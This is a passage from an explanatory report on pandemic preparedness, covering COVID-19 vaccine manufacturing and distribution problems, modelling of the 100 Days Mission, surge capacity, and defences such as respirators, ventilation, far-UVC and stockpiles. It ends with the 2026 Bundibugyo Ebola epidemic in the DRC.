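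AstraZeneca spread production most widely. Oxford had begun transferring its process to five sites in four countries before it partnered with AstraZeneca on 30 April 2020, and the network later grew to more than 16 contract manufacturers making the active ingredient. Each new site added work for the same experts, who had to teach the factory to make the product and then prove that it had succeeded. One Belgian plant produced less than expected.

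The worst failure was at a factory in Maryland run by Emergent BioSolutions, which was making the active ingredient for both AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines. After serious quality problems were discovered in March 2021, the US government moved AstraZeneca's production elsewhere and put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant. Contamination forced the company to discard 75 million doses and stopped production for months. Vaccine that a South African company had bottled using Emergent's ingredient also had to be destroyed. Johnson & Johnson cut its production target for 2021 from 1 billion doses to between 500 and 600 million.

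Manufacturing problems also caused much of the delay between Novavax's good trial results in January 2021 and its vaccine's clearance by WHO and European regulators that December. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only factory in 2019, so it had to transfer its process to companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. The purity of the product varied from one factory to the next. Regulators cleared the vaccine using data from the Serum Institute of India, 20 months after Novavax had chosen its design.

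Even good production figures could mislead people about how soon everyone would be protected. In September 2021 the drug industry predicted that it would make enough vaccine for every adult in the world by January 2022. Fernandes, Hassan and Sridhar (2022), in *Building resilient health-care supply chains to manage pandemics*, note that manufacturers had not foreseen the need for boosters, the vaccination of children or the number of wasted doses.

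### Who got the doses

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to supply enough for 20 per cent of each country's population, starting with health workers. WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40 per cent by the end of 2021. More than 40 countries missed the first target and more than 90 missed the second. By February 2022 several rich countries had passed 90 per cent coverage, while only about 11 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose. That share rose to 16 per cent by May. At that pace, low-income countries would have reached 70 per cent around the beginning of 2025.

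Rich countries signed contracts early and bought most of the first doses. Several producing countries, including India, restricted exports, and COVAX did not reach its $10 billion funding target until June 2021. The Center for Global Development cites Agarwal and Reed's argument that having that money in March 2020 could have let poorer countries enter the market at the same time as rich ones. But rich countries might still have outbid them.

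CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, blames vaccine inequity on the uneven spread of factories and, above all, the shortage of doses. "Where there is scarcity there will be inequity," he said, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). More doses would have helped, but so would sharing the existing ones differently. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries in the first months of vaccination. If they had vaccinated people at the same daily rate as selected rich countries, they could have avoided between 54 and 94 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths. If they had received the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, they could have avoided between 6 and 50 per cent.

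Countries can agree on sharing more easily before they know which of them will need the doses most. The Brown University Pandemic Center and its partners recommend deciding before an emergency how to allocate scarce early doses, including how to rank soldiers relative to civilians. A government facing thousands of deaths at home may still break a sharing agreement. Shafira and McDonnell therefore consider who owns a factory, who financed it and which countries supply its materials, since each can affect who gets its first doses.

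### What vaccines in 100 days would have achieved

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the actual vaccination campaign prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, counting only deaths that would have been officially reported as COVID-19. Several of the same researchers later estimated that the mission would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths, a figure CEPI uses to promote it.

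For the later estimate, *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) modelled the spread of infection in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. The study adjusted its model to reproduce each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), then reran it with vaccination starting 232 days earlier, so that the global campaign began on 20 April 2020. In the main scenario, each country kept its actual restrictions and pace of vaccination. This gave 8.33 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021, or 57 per cent of the excess deaths in that period.

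The researchers also tested two additions. The first removed supply shortages, so that every country could start vaccinating on 20 April and never ran short of doses. The second strengthened health services and distribution enough for every country to vaccinate at least 40 per cent of its people in the first year. Governments with earlier vaccines would probably have reopened sooner, so they also ran versions in which restrictions ended either gradually, with schools reopening first, or within two months of reaching a vaccination target.

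| Deaths averted by the end of 2021 | Actual restrictions | Gradual reopening | Fast reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier vaccines only | 8.33 million | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| Earlier vaccines, more production and better delivery | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

Without the extra production and delivery, the benefit is 24 per cent smaller if restrictions stay as they were and 37 per cent smaller with fast reopening. The 37 per cent figure is probably more realistic, since Barnsley and colleagues doubt that governments would have kept their restrictions while vaccinating so many people. With earlier vaccines alone, fast reopening would also have spared the average country 70 days of restrictions, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

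Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.8 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted, because many of them had vaccinated few people before the Delta wave of 2021. High-income countries account for only 1.33 million, because their actual campaigns had already prevented most vaccine-preventable deaths. Low-income countries account for only 260,000, partly because their populations are smaller and younger.

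The main estimate moves the whole vaccination campaign forward by 232 days, which assumes that the supply of doses would also have come 232 days earlier. But Pfizer was only beginning to expand production in May 2020, so a vaccine authorised on 20 April would have had very few doses available. The estimated 8.33 million lives saved therefore depend on both faster authorisation and equally early mass production. Faster authorisation alone would have saved fewer lives, but the model has no scenario that shows how many fewer.

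Other uncertainties could change the result in either direction. People might have taken fewer precautions if they had known a vaccine was coming, or governments might have imposed stricter rules for a shorter time. Earlier vaccination could have slowed the emergence of new variants or favoured ones that escape immunity. CEPI funded the study and, according to the paper, gave the researchers full freedom in designing it.

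The economic figures also depend on what is valued. In the main scenario, valuing each life saved gives $22.61 trillion, while valuing the years of life saved gives $14.35 trillion. Avoided productivity losses and hospital costs come to only $1.45 trillion.

### The second 100 days

Ikoona and colleagues describe a "second 100 days" after authorisation in which to produce, share and deliver enough doses. Vaccinating 70 per cent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, or about 5.8 billion, would take about 11.6 billion doses if each person needs two.

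days to produce enough = 100 + 30.4 × (doses needed / monthly output)

The table's higher output level, 900 million doses a month, is the 2021 average. The lower level, about 344 million a month, comes from an estimate by Sparrow and colleagues, cited by Shafira and McDonnell, that the world's flu-vaccine factories could make 4.13 billion doses of a pandemic flu vaccine in a year under moderately good conditions. Sparrow and colleagues' best case was twice as high.

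| Monthly output | Enough for one dose each | Enough for two doses each |
|---|---|---|
| 344 million | Day 610 | Day 1,130 |
| 900 million | Day 300 | Day 490 |

To make all 11.6 billion doses in the second 100 days, factories would need to produce about 3.5 billion a month, nearly four times the 2021 average. A vaccine that works after one dose would halve that rate, which may help more than any likely improvement in factories. Vaccinating only the people at highest risk would also take far less time.

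The table is optimistic because it assumes full output from day 100. If output instead rose steadily from zero over six months, every date would be about three months later. At-risk manufacturing can recover some of that time, but it means paying for doses that may prove useless. The Brown University Pandemic Center and its partners want health and defence departments to agree before an emergency on how to share this cost.

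### Four ways to have spare capacity

Governments can build new plants, keep factories staffed and running between emergencies (warm capacity), reserve commercial production lines, or support factories in regions that have few. These options overlap, since a regional factory can also be kept running between emergencies. The table uses published figures where they exist and rough judgements elsewhere.

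| Option | Cost | Time to set up | Time to switch in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | $50 million to more than $700 million | Up to about five years | None if built for the right platform |
| Warm capacity | A plant, plus staff and materials every year | Years for a new plant, less for an existing one | About five weeks to a first large batch on a familiar platform |
| Reserved commercial line | A regular fee to the owner | Months to agree a contract | About five weeks on a familiar platform, probably months on a new one |
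| Regional factory | Similar to any new plant, often with higher costs per dose | Years, including staff training | As for warm capacity if it stays busy |

The estimates in the switching time column are the least certain. Shafira and McDonnell reviewed 17 studies of manufacturing capacity and found no systematic data on how fast factories can change products. Many of the studies rely on surveys, and manufacturers trying to attract customers may exaggerate their capacity. Totals can also be misleading. The flu estimate, for example, includes factories that grow the virus in eggs, which cannot simply start making mRNA.

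A new plant will be finished too late if it is ordered only after a threat is detected. Pfizer once spent five years and $600 million building one American site. Prefabricated cleanrooms, which Pfizer used during the pandemic, can shorten construction considerably, but the owner still has to train staff and satisfy regulators.

CEPI wants warm capacity to be a network of factories that can activate within days, according to *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* (Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues, 2025). Activation is only the first step in the five weeks. To be ready, a factory needs qualified staff, emergency contracts for materials and, as Kim and colleagues suggest, practice runs of the production process. The cheapest way to keep all this in place is to make vaccines that people buy every year. The South Korean company SK bioscience plans to do this and switch to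 a pandemic vaccine when needed. But the world needs a limited number of routine vaccines, so normal sales are unlikely to support enough factories for 3.5 billion doses a month.

Reserving commercial production lines avoids paying for a whole factory. The European Union's scheme, EU FAB, pays manufacturers to keep capacity available. But an emergency order displaces whatever the line was making. Novavax lost its place at Emergent's factory in 2020 because the US government wanted the space for other vaccines. A reservation is also of little use if the factory can't get lipids or filters, so the contract needs to cover supplies.

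Regional factories mainly protect against export bans. Africa could make only 1 per cent of its vaccine supply in 2020. CEPI has committed up to $145 million to a partnership with BioNTech in Kigali, Rwanda, according to CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*. In an emergency, it is quicker to bring in a regional manufacturer that already uses the platform than to train one from scratch. Not every country can have a factory, though, and small plants tend to be expensive to run. One expert interviewed by Shafira and McDonnell suggested spreading input production across countries while keeping the factories large. Each country would then make something the others needed, which could discourage export bans.

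Paying to keep existing factories ready for emergency production looks like the best first investment, because it avoids years of construction. Some of these factories should be outside the richest countries, since extra doses do little for a country that can't import them. In a small outbreak, stored doses can make surge capacity unnecessary. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine, and health workers began receiving them within ten days of the outbreak's declaration.

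### Getting vaccines to people in Sierra Leone

Ikoona and colleagues argue that the 100 Days Mission's timeline ends too early. They studied three vaccination campaigns in Sierra Leone and traced each through 11 steps, from national authorisation and funding to cold storage, staff training, safety monitoring and public trust. A failure at any step can delay the others.

Sierra Leone gave its first COVID-19 vaccination on 15 March 2021, 45 days after European regulators authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine. The country was ready to start quickly because it had kept freezers and emergency procedures from the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. But COVAX could send only 96,000 doses at first, and after nine weeks 62,132 people had received a dose. The share of people aged 12 or over who were fully vaccinated reached 73.2 per cent in December 2022 and an estimated 86.7 per cent in October 2023.

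Lack of supply explains the slow start, but reaching most of the country also took a lot of work. Health workers gave more than 84 per cent of the doses in special campaigns or intensified rounds of routine vaccination. The number of surge teams grew from 299 in the first three campaigns to 1,385 in the later ones. In rural areas, taking vaccines to people and mobilising communities raised uptake by about 26 percentage points within two or three days, so distance and inconvenience had probably been keeping many people away.

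For Ebola, by contrast, a vaccine was available, but 1,851 days passed between its European authorisation in November 2019 and the start of Sierra Leone's nationwide preventive vaccination in December 2024. Most of the delay arose outside Sierra Leone, because WHO did not recommend preventive vaccination of health and other frontline workers in high-risk areas until May 2024, and Gavi opened its programme the next month. The country launched its campaign six months later and reached 17,454 of 20,621 targeted workers within three weeks.

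Mpox vaccination began 106 days after the country confirmed its first case in January 2025, even though the vaccine was already established and the health service used staff and systems from the earlier campaigns. By 14 December, the day before the government declared the outbreak over, 186,053 people had received a vaccine.

The three intervals can't be ranked because they start from different events. Three of the researchers also have roles at Sierra Leone's public health agency, which helped them reconstruct events but gives them a reason to judge the agency kindly. Their evidence that delivery can be slow even when doses exist is still convincing because the dates come mostly from public records.

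They propose measuring two intervals for the second 100 days, one from a fixed starting event to the first vaccination and another from the first vaccination to a stated level of coverage. Countries would rehearse the whole process every year and estimate the cost of fixing any problems they found. Funding the fixes may be harder than finding the problems. The Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for preparedness, received requests for more than $2.5 billion in its first round and awarded $338 million.

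## Slowing the spread with masks, clean air and stockpiles

Suppose 1,000 people have caught a new virus by the time someone raises the alarm. If infections double every 7 days and nothing slows them, there will be about 20 million after 100 days. If they double every 14 days, there will be 141,000, and if they double every 30 days, there will be 10,000. A vaccine ready on day 100 would come in time for the slowest of these epidemics but too late for millions of people in the fastest, and manufacturers would still need months to make enough doses for everyone else. The 100-day target therefore depends on other measures to slow the spread.

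Even small cuts in transmission make a large difference because growth compounds. Suppose everyone who catches the virus passes it on exactly five days later. If infections double every seven days, each infected person infects about 1.64 others. The table shows the effect of preventing a share of those infections from the day of the alarm onward.

| Cut in transmission | Doubling time | Infections on day 100 |
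|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 20 million |
| 20% | 13 days | 230,000 |
| 30% | 25 days | 16,000 |

A cut of 39 per cent would stop the growth. But if the virus were as contagious as measles, with each patient otherwise infecting 15 people, the epidemic would shrink only if measures prevented more than 93 per cent of transmission.

Respirators, ventilation, air filters and germicidal light work against airborne germs even when no one knows which germ is spreading. They can work from the first day of an outbreak, but only if people already have them.

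### Respirators

*Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains that cloth and surgical masks fit loosely, so air leaks around the edges. A respirator seals against the face, so nearly all the air passes through its filter. Hospitals mostly use disposable respirators such as the N95. Reusable ones, also called elastomeric respirators, have a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters. Powered respirators use a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air to the wearer.

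The protection factor, the usual measure of how well these devices work, is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, 1 per cent of the particles get in. The figures below come from *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defences that should work against any pathogen.

| Type | Price each | Daily cost per person over six months | Protection factor |
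|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | Under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Reusable half-mask | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | About 10,000 |

A standard way to turn particles into infections is the Wells-Riley model. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the research organisation RAND, used it to work out how much protection workers would need. In its simplest form:

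risk of infection = 1 − e^(−*D*/*F*)

Here *D* is the average number of infectious doses a person would inhale without protection, and *F* is the protection factor. Suppose a worker would inhale three doses in a shift, which gives a 95 per cent chance of infection. An N95 with a factor of 10 cuts that to 26 per cent, and a reusable respirator with a factor of 100 cuts it to 3 per cent. But over 100 such shifts, the worker with the reusable respirator still has a 95 per cent chance of infection.

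If infected people also wear respirators that filter the air they breathe out, the two 100-fold reductions multiply to 10,000-fold, and the risk over 100 shifts drops to 3 per cent. *The Four Pillars* estimates that measles in a typical workplace infects at most about one person every four minutes. A 10,000-fold reduction would lower that to at most about one person every 40,000 minutes, or 83 eight-hour shifts.

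Many older reusable respirators let exhaled air out unfiltered, but some newer ones filter air in both directions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis which found that N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu. It recommends better equipment, such as reusable respirators.

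Protection factors measure particles, though, and are little help in predicting how people behave over a long shift. A 2018 National Academies report supported reusable respirators for health workers but found that hospitals still had to solve problems with storage, cleaning, training and comfort, according to Infection Control Today's *Reusable Respirators are an Effective Option for Protecting Healthcare Personnel* (2018). Early results from US government researchers suggest that workers can disinfect the respirators safely. People who can't wear a tight facepiece, for religious reasons or because they use an assistive device, would need powered respirators, which are expensive and can be very loud.

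American employers who hand out reusable respirators must normally run a full safety programme, including medical evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists wants the workplace safety regulator to say in advance when it would relax these rules. Otherwise, a company with a respirator for every worker could spend the first weeks of a pandemic meeting these requirements.

### Ventilation and filters

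Ventilation replaces stale air with outdoor air, while filters remove particles from the air already in the room. Engineers compare the two in equivalent air changes. One equivalent air change removes or inactivates 63 per cent of the airborne germs, according to the US Department of Energy (2022). Some germs remain because clean air mixes with dirty air as it enters. The share left after *n* air changes is e^(−*n*), or about 5 per cent after three.

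If an infected person stays in a room, germs build up until the air loses them as fast as the person releases them. The concentration is then inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that can provide 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour in every vital workplace. In a room that already has two air changes an hour, adding 2.5 would cut the concentration by 56 per cent, and adding ten would cut it by 83 per cent. Neither helps much when two people talk face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before it mixes with the room's air.

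Opening windows costs nothing in mild weather, but fans and heating make high ventilation rates expensive. ASHRAE 241, an American engineering standard, sets clean-air targets for reducing infection. Meeting these targets through ventilation would require impractically high rates in many classrooms, gyms and restaurants, according to *A Blueprint for Far-UVC Use in Sustainable Air Disinfection* (2025).

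Portable filters are easier to add. The cheapest include a household fan with a good filter attached and the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a fan on top of a cube of filters that people can build themselves. American homes contain about 100 million floor and window fans, according to *The Four Pillars*, so in an emergency filters would probably run short before fans. Noise matters more than it might seem, because people unplug noisy machines.

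*Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* models a mass programme of clean-air measures and estimates that it would cut the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68 per cent. A reduction that large would stop a virus that each patient passes to three others. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would still infect about five, and the epidemic would keep growing until people also wore respirators or stayed at home.

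Upgrading whole buildings is also slow and expensive. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* puts the cost for the United States at $120 billion to $420 billion, which seems to cover only public buildings.

### Far-UVC light

Ultraviolet light can inactivate germs by damaging their genetic material. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet, at about 254 nanometres, also harms skin and eyes, so installers aim it at the top of a room, where air currents carry germs through it. William Wells and colleagues showed decades ago that this setup drastically reduced the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia, according to Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses*.

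Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light, between 200 and 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that very little gets through the outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, but germs are small enough for it to pass through them. Far-UVC lamps could therefore shine on a room full of people and clean the air between them.

In one test, far-UVC cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 per cent, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025). That is equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour, if the chamber already had about three.

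Ordinary installations do much less. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) modelled a single $500 lamp in a 30-square-metre room. It provided 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour when new and an average of 9.8 over its life. That was the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, whose values ranged from 0.4 to 44. Nobody would know at first where a new virus fell in that range.

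Kaufman was replying to Damon Binder, who had argued that filters were cheaper. The table gives Kaufman's estimates of what it costs to provide one equivalent air change an hour for five years. He assumes that people run filters at half speed because of the noise. The large room covers 240 square metres.

| Device | Small room | Large room | Large room, 6-metre ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial filter unit | $106 | $848 | $2,035 |
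| Fan with one filter | $158 | $1,264 | $3,033 |
| Corsi-Rosenthal box | $190 | $1,520 | $3,648 |
| Far-UVC lamp | $53 | $230 | $316 |

The lamp's advantage grows with room size because its light travels further before hitting a wall, while a filter cleans the same volume of air wherever it stands. Kaufman's large-room figures for the lamp seem to leave out its gradual dimming, which would raise them to about $270 and $370 without changing the ranking. In a small room, the best filter run at full speed costs the same as the lamp. Binder agreed about large rooms but thought Kaufman might be overstating how much filters lose at lower speeds.

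Filters also remove smoke, pollen and dust. When a reader in Nigeria pointed out that the lamp cost about nine times the monthly minimum wage there, Kaufman recommended a filter instead, though that would still cost nearly two months' minimum wage.

#### Is it safe?

Early safety studies are encouraging. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) describes hairless mice that received 396 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) five days a week for 66 weeks without any effect. A human volunteer's skin showed only slight bronzing after 18,000 mJ/cm². But there were few such studies, and hardly any could show the effects of decades of exposure. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs.

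Standards bodies have set very different limits based on this evidence. An American body of workplace hygienists limits skin exposure to 478 mJ/cm² a day, while the main international body limits it to 23. A dose of 1 to 2 mJ/cm² inactivates 90 per cent of germs. If a lamp spreads the American limit over eight hours, air at the same distance as the skin gets that dose in one or two minutes, compared with 21 to 42 minutes under the international limit.

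Hospitals are reluctant to install the lamps without agreed exposure limits and product standards, according to *Lighting The Way* (2025), Pandora Report's commentary on a plan for the technology by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity. Blueprint argues that no company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious institutions want, so somebody else has to coordinate and pay for the research.

The largest gap is the lack of evidence that far-UVC lamps prevent infections in ordinary buildings. In March 2025, *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of Blueprint's plan, described real-world data on safety and effectiveness as still pending. *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the lamps would be highly cost-effective in Switzerland and Germany, but it relied on a model and also called for real-world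 validation. Esvelt suggests a simple trial in which an employer with many sites would install lamps at all of them, switch on a random half, and test the occupants for infections over a year.

#### How fast could buildings get clean air?

If essential workers share rooms in groups of ten, one $500 lamp per room costs $50 a worker, about the price of a reusable respirator. Covering 50 million workers would take 5 million lamps and $2.5 billion, before installation. A lamp can be fitted in hours, but today's market is small, so making 5 million lamps and training people to position them safely would probably take years.

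*Everyday Clean Air* argues that stockpiling would not be enough, because it would cover only the most critical uses. It proposes fitting perhaps 10 per cent of rooms with air-cleaning equipment before a pandemic. When one began, factories would already be making the equipment, installers would know how to fit it, and the public would be used to it. People would buy it to avoid ordinary colds and flu, which makes the plan easier to fund than one that relied only on fear of a pandemic.

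Some emergency options may be faster. *The Four Pillars* suggests triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical whose vapour seems to kill germs and be safe to breathe. American factories make about 80,000 tonnes a year. Depending on the dose and the ventilation, that could be enough for only the country's industrial buildings or for twice as many buildings as it has. Researchers would need to narrow that range and test the vapour's safety before anyone relied on it.

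### How the American stockpile ran short

The United States keeps emergency medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government distributed more than 85.1 million disposable respirators from the stockpile, according to the National Academies, and did not replace most of them. In March 2020 the US health department said it had about 12 million N95 respirators in date and 5 million that had expired. It estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion of them in a year.

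An executive from the manufacturer 3M told a National Academies workshop that many hospitals and industrial companies also had no stocks of their own, so they all tried to buy masks at once. Hospitals ended up reusing single-use masks. Increasing production can take months (Center for Health Security, 2025), and much of the world was competing for the output of the same foreign factories.

The shortage then turned into a glut. According to a speaker at another National Academies workshop, regulators let in more foreign respirators in April 2020, and American manufacturers could not compete with the large supply of cheap Chinese ones that followed. Congress later withdrew payments meant to keep spare American production lines ready for use.

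By 2022 the stockpile had grown to about 540 million N95s. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, that would still last less than 11 days. Federal agencies also bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, enough for roughly one essential worker in 18.

The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and in 2022 it had about 1.7 million courses of tecovirimat, an antiviral it bought for smallpox. In 2024 it ordered 4.8 million doses of vaccine against H5 bird flu. None of these would work against a new coronavirus, and tecovirimat has worked less well than hoped against mpox, a close relative of smallpox. Respirators are a safer choice because they work against any airborne germ, including new ones.

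### Designing a better stockpile

Disposable respirators are a poor choice for a large reserve. Giving 50 million workers one N95 a day for six months would take 9 billion N95s and cost $4.5 billion to $9 billion. They last about five years in storage, so the government would have to use or throw away 1.8 billion every year. One reusable respirator can last a worker the whole pandemic, and a supply of them takes up about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space needed for the equivalent N95s.

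Reusable respirators expire too. The Federation of American Scientists gives a shelf life of ten years for many facepieces and five for filters, though *The Four Pillars* says manufacturers typically recommend storing the facepiece for only about five years. Selling older stock to people who will use it before it expires reduces waste, and BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes this rotation for a national six-month reserve. Construction companies and factories would be natural buyers because they already use reusable respirators.

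A central warehouse lets officials send supplies where an outbreak is worst, but someone then has to deliver them. In a comment on *The Four Pillars*, one reader doubted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could get respirators to workers nationwide within 24 hours. The agency would have to know where each respirator should go, find enough people to move them, and stop others from diverting them. Another reader thought the military's logistics agency could do it.

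The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping one respirator per essential worker at the workplace, which would avoid most of the delivery problem. Each respirator takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug. Federal agencies could make workplace storage a condition of the emergency-preparedness grants that many hospitals and power companies already receive. A small central reserve would still be useful for new staff, replacements and workplaces that ignored the rule.

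Somebody also has to decide when to release stockpiled supplies. In the American system, states usually request supplies and the federal health department decides what to release. That is reasonable for scarce medicines but slow for respirators already stored at workplaces. A better rule would let each employer hand them out at the first official warning, without waiting for a declared emergency. A false alarm would waste little, since workers could clean the respirators and put them back. Employers could also use them during wildfires or bad flu seasons to give staff some practice.

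### A respirator for every essential American worker

Buying a reusable respirator for each of about 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, at $20 to $40 each. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each, which would bring the total for all 50 million to $2.5 billion. Replacing the filters after five years would add $10 to $20 per worker. If the respirators cost $20 to $40, the total with filters would be $3 to $6 per worker per year over a decade, compared with the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of around $3.

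Like the price, the number of workers who would need respirators is uncertain. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that protecting between 12 million and 45 million people would be enough to keep American infrastructure running while everyone else stayed at home. It estimates that the country could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, so the plan depends on paying less than current American prices. Some foreign manufacturers claim to make respirators for less than $5.

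Delivering 50 million respirators over two years would require about 2.1 million a month, more than 18 times the average pace of federal purchases in 2023 and 2024. Small budgets probably limited those purchases more than factory capacity did, so two years seems achievable with a large, firm order. Respirators stored at work would then take a day or less to put into use.

If the order were placed only after the alarm, delivering 50 million within 100 days would take 500,000 a day, from factories whose own workers might be ill or afraid to come in. If manufacturers needed three months to increase production, an epidemic doubling every week would grow more than 7,000-fold before most workers received anything.

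### Esvelt's case that vaccines will come too late

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded SecureBio, thinks governments rely too heavily on vaccines. He argues that no matter how quickly scientists design a vaccine, it can't be tested, approved, manufactured and distributed fast enough to keep up with the fastest outbreaks. His main example is the Omicron variant of COVID-19. A hundred days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it in November 2021, it had infected about a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans. An outbreak that began in several airports at once would spread even faster. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

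Omicron is a fair test of speed. For a virus to go from 1,000 infections to a quarter of the American population in 100 days, infections have to double about every six days, which is close to the fastest case at the start of this section. But most people knew by then that Omicron was milder than earlier variants, and few governments tried hard to stop it. People facing a much deadlier virus would probably stay at home more, which would slow its spread. So although Omicron shows that a 100-day vaccine can come too late, one might still arrive in time against some other dangerous viruses.

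Esvelt concludes that countries should concentrate on preventing infection. His first priority is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care going, because a society that loses them could collapse even if most people avoid the virus. He estimates that workers in these services and in critical manufacturing make up just over 10 per cent of the American population. He would give them powered respirators comfortable enough to wear all day. Everyone else would benefit from far-UVC light and better ventilation, which work without people having to remember to do anything.

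He still wants faster vaccines, but American spending plans strongly favour medicine. The pandemic plan he cites requested more than two-thirds of its money for biomedical work. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* also criticises the US countermeasures programme for tying some of its resources mainly to drugs and vaccines.

#### Would people wear the equipment?

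Taking a respirator off for even a small part of the day removes most of its benefit. If a worker wears one for a share *w* of the time spent near others, the overall protection factor is:

1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*F*)

A respirator with a protection factor of 100 gives an overall factor of only about 9 if it is worn 90 per cent of the time. A powered respirator with a factor of 10,000, worn as often, would raise that to just 10. Wearing the cheaper one 99 per cent of the time gives a factor of 50. Comfort and a safe place to eat lunch therefore reduce exposure more than a better filter does, which supports Esvelt's emphasis on comfort but not the expense of powered respirators for everyone.

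*The Four Pillars* predicts that people will wear respirators properly if infection means almost certain death. That is plausible for a visibly lethal disease, but much less so for one that seems mild or takes years to cause harm. Patel and colleagues assume that officials act quickly and that the public widely complies, so their results show what the equipment could achieve at best. Esvelt accepts that respirators only work if people are willing to wear them, which is his main reason for also wanting defences built into buildings.

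#### Can countries afford it?

Esvelt estimates that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per person protected, equipping 50 million workers would cost less than $15 billion. But powered respirators now sell for $600 to $2,500 each, so buying 50 million would cost $30 billion to $125 billion. His estimate depends on someone designing a much cheaper model. Reusable half-masks are already on sale at a small fraction of the price of powered respirators, so they look like the better purchase for now.

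Far-UVC has become much cheaper since 2022, when Esvelt put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres. Kaufman's $500 lamp should last about five years, though a large room would need several to get the same amount of light. Esvelt doubts that today's lamps alone could contain a virus as contagious as measles. He hopes far-UVC LEDs will eventually be powerful enough to clean the air between two people as they talk, but in 2022 their efficiency still had to improve at least 50-fold to compete on price.

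#### What if the disease doesn't spread through the air?

Respirators and air filters don't protect against contaminated water or insect bites. Far-UVC can disinfect surfaces, but only where the light reaches them. Even an airborne virus can infect a worker who touches the outside of a respirator while taking it off and then rubs an eye. Esvelt wants respirators that people can remove and sterilise safely, and extra clothing for health workers who might come into contact with infected fluids.

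He focuses on respiratory viruses because they are the hardest to avoid. *The Four Pillars* adds that rich countries have largely controlled waterborne disease but still suffer respiratory pandemics. This is a good reason to buy respirators and air cleaners first, but a stockpile of only these would be poorly suited to some outbreaks. Ebola viruses spread mainly through direct contact with body fluids, so health workers need gloves, gowns and face shields, and families need help to bury the dead safely.

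## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic as a test of the mission

The Bundibugyo epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one of 2014 to 2016. By 2 December 2026 the country had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, so day 100 was 25 August. No regulator had approved a vaccine against the virus by then, or by the end of November.

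### A known virus without a vaccine

The consultancy Dalberg (2026) counts six known species of Ebola virus, four of which make people ill. One of the four, Bundibugyo virus, caused outbreaks in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012. Scientists suspect that bats carry it between outbreaks. About half of the people with confirmed infections in 2026 have died.

A different species, Zaire ebolavirus, caused the West African epidemic, which had more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. Governments then paid for vaccines and treatments against that species, and the epidemic lasted long enough for researchers to test a vaccine in people at risk. That vaccine, Ervebo, is a modified livestock virus that carries the surface protein of Zaire ebolavirus. Bundibugyo virus has its own version of the protein, and nobody knew whether immunity to one virus would protect people against the other. IPPS's *Day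 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) describes the few animal studies on this as inconclusive.

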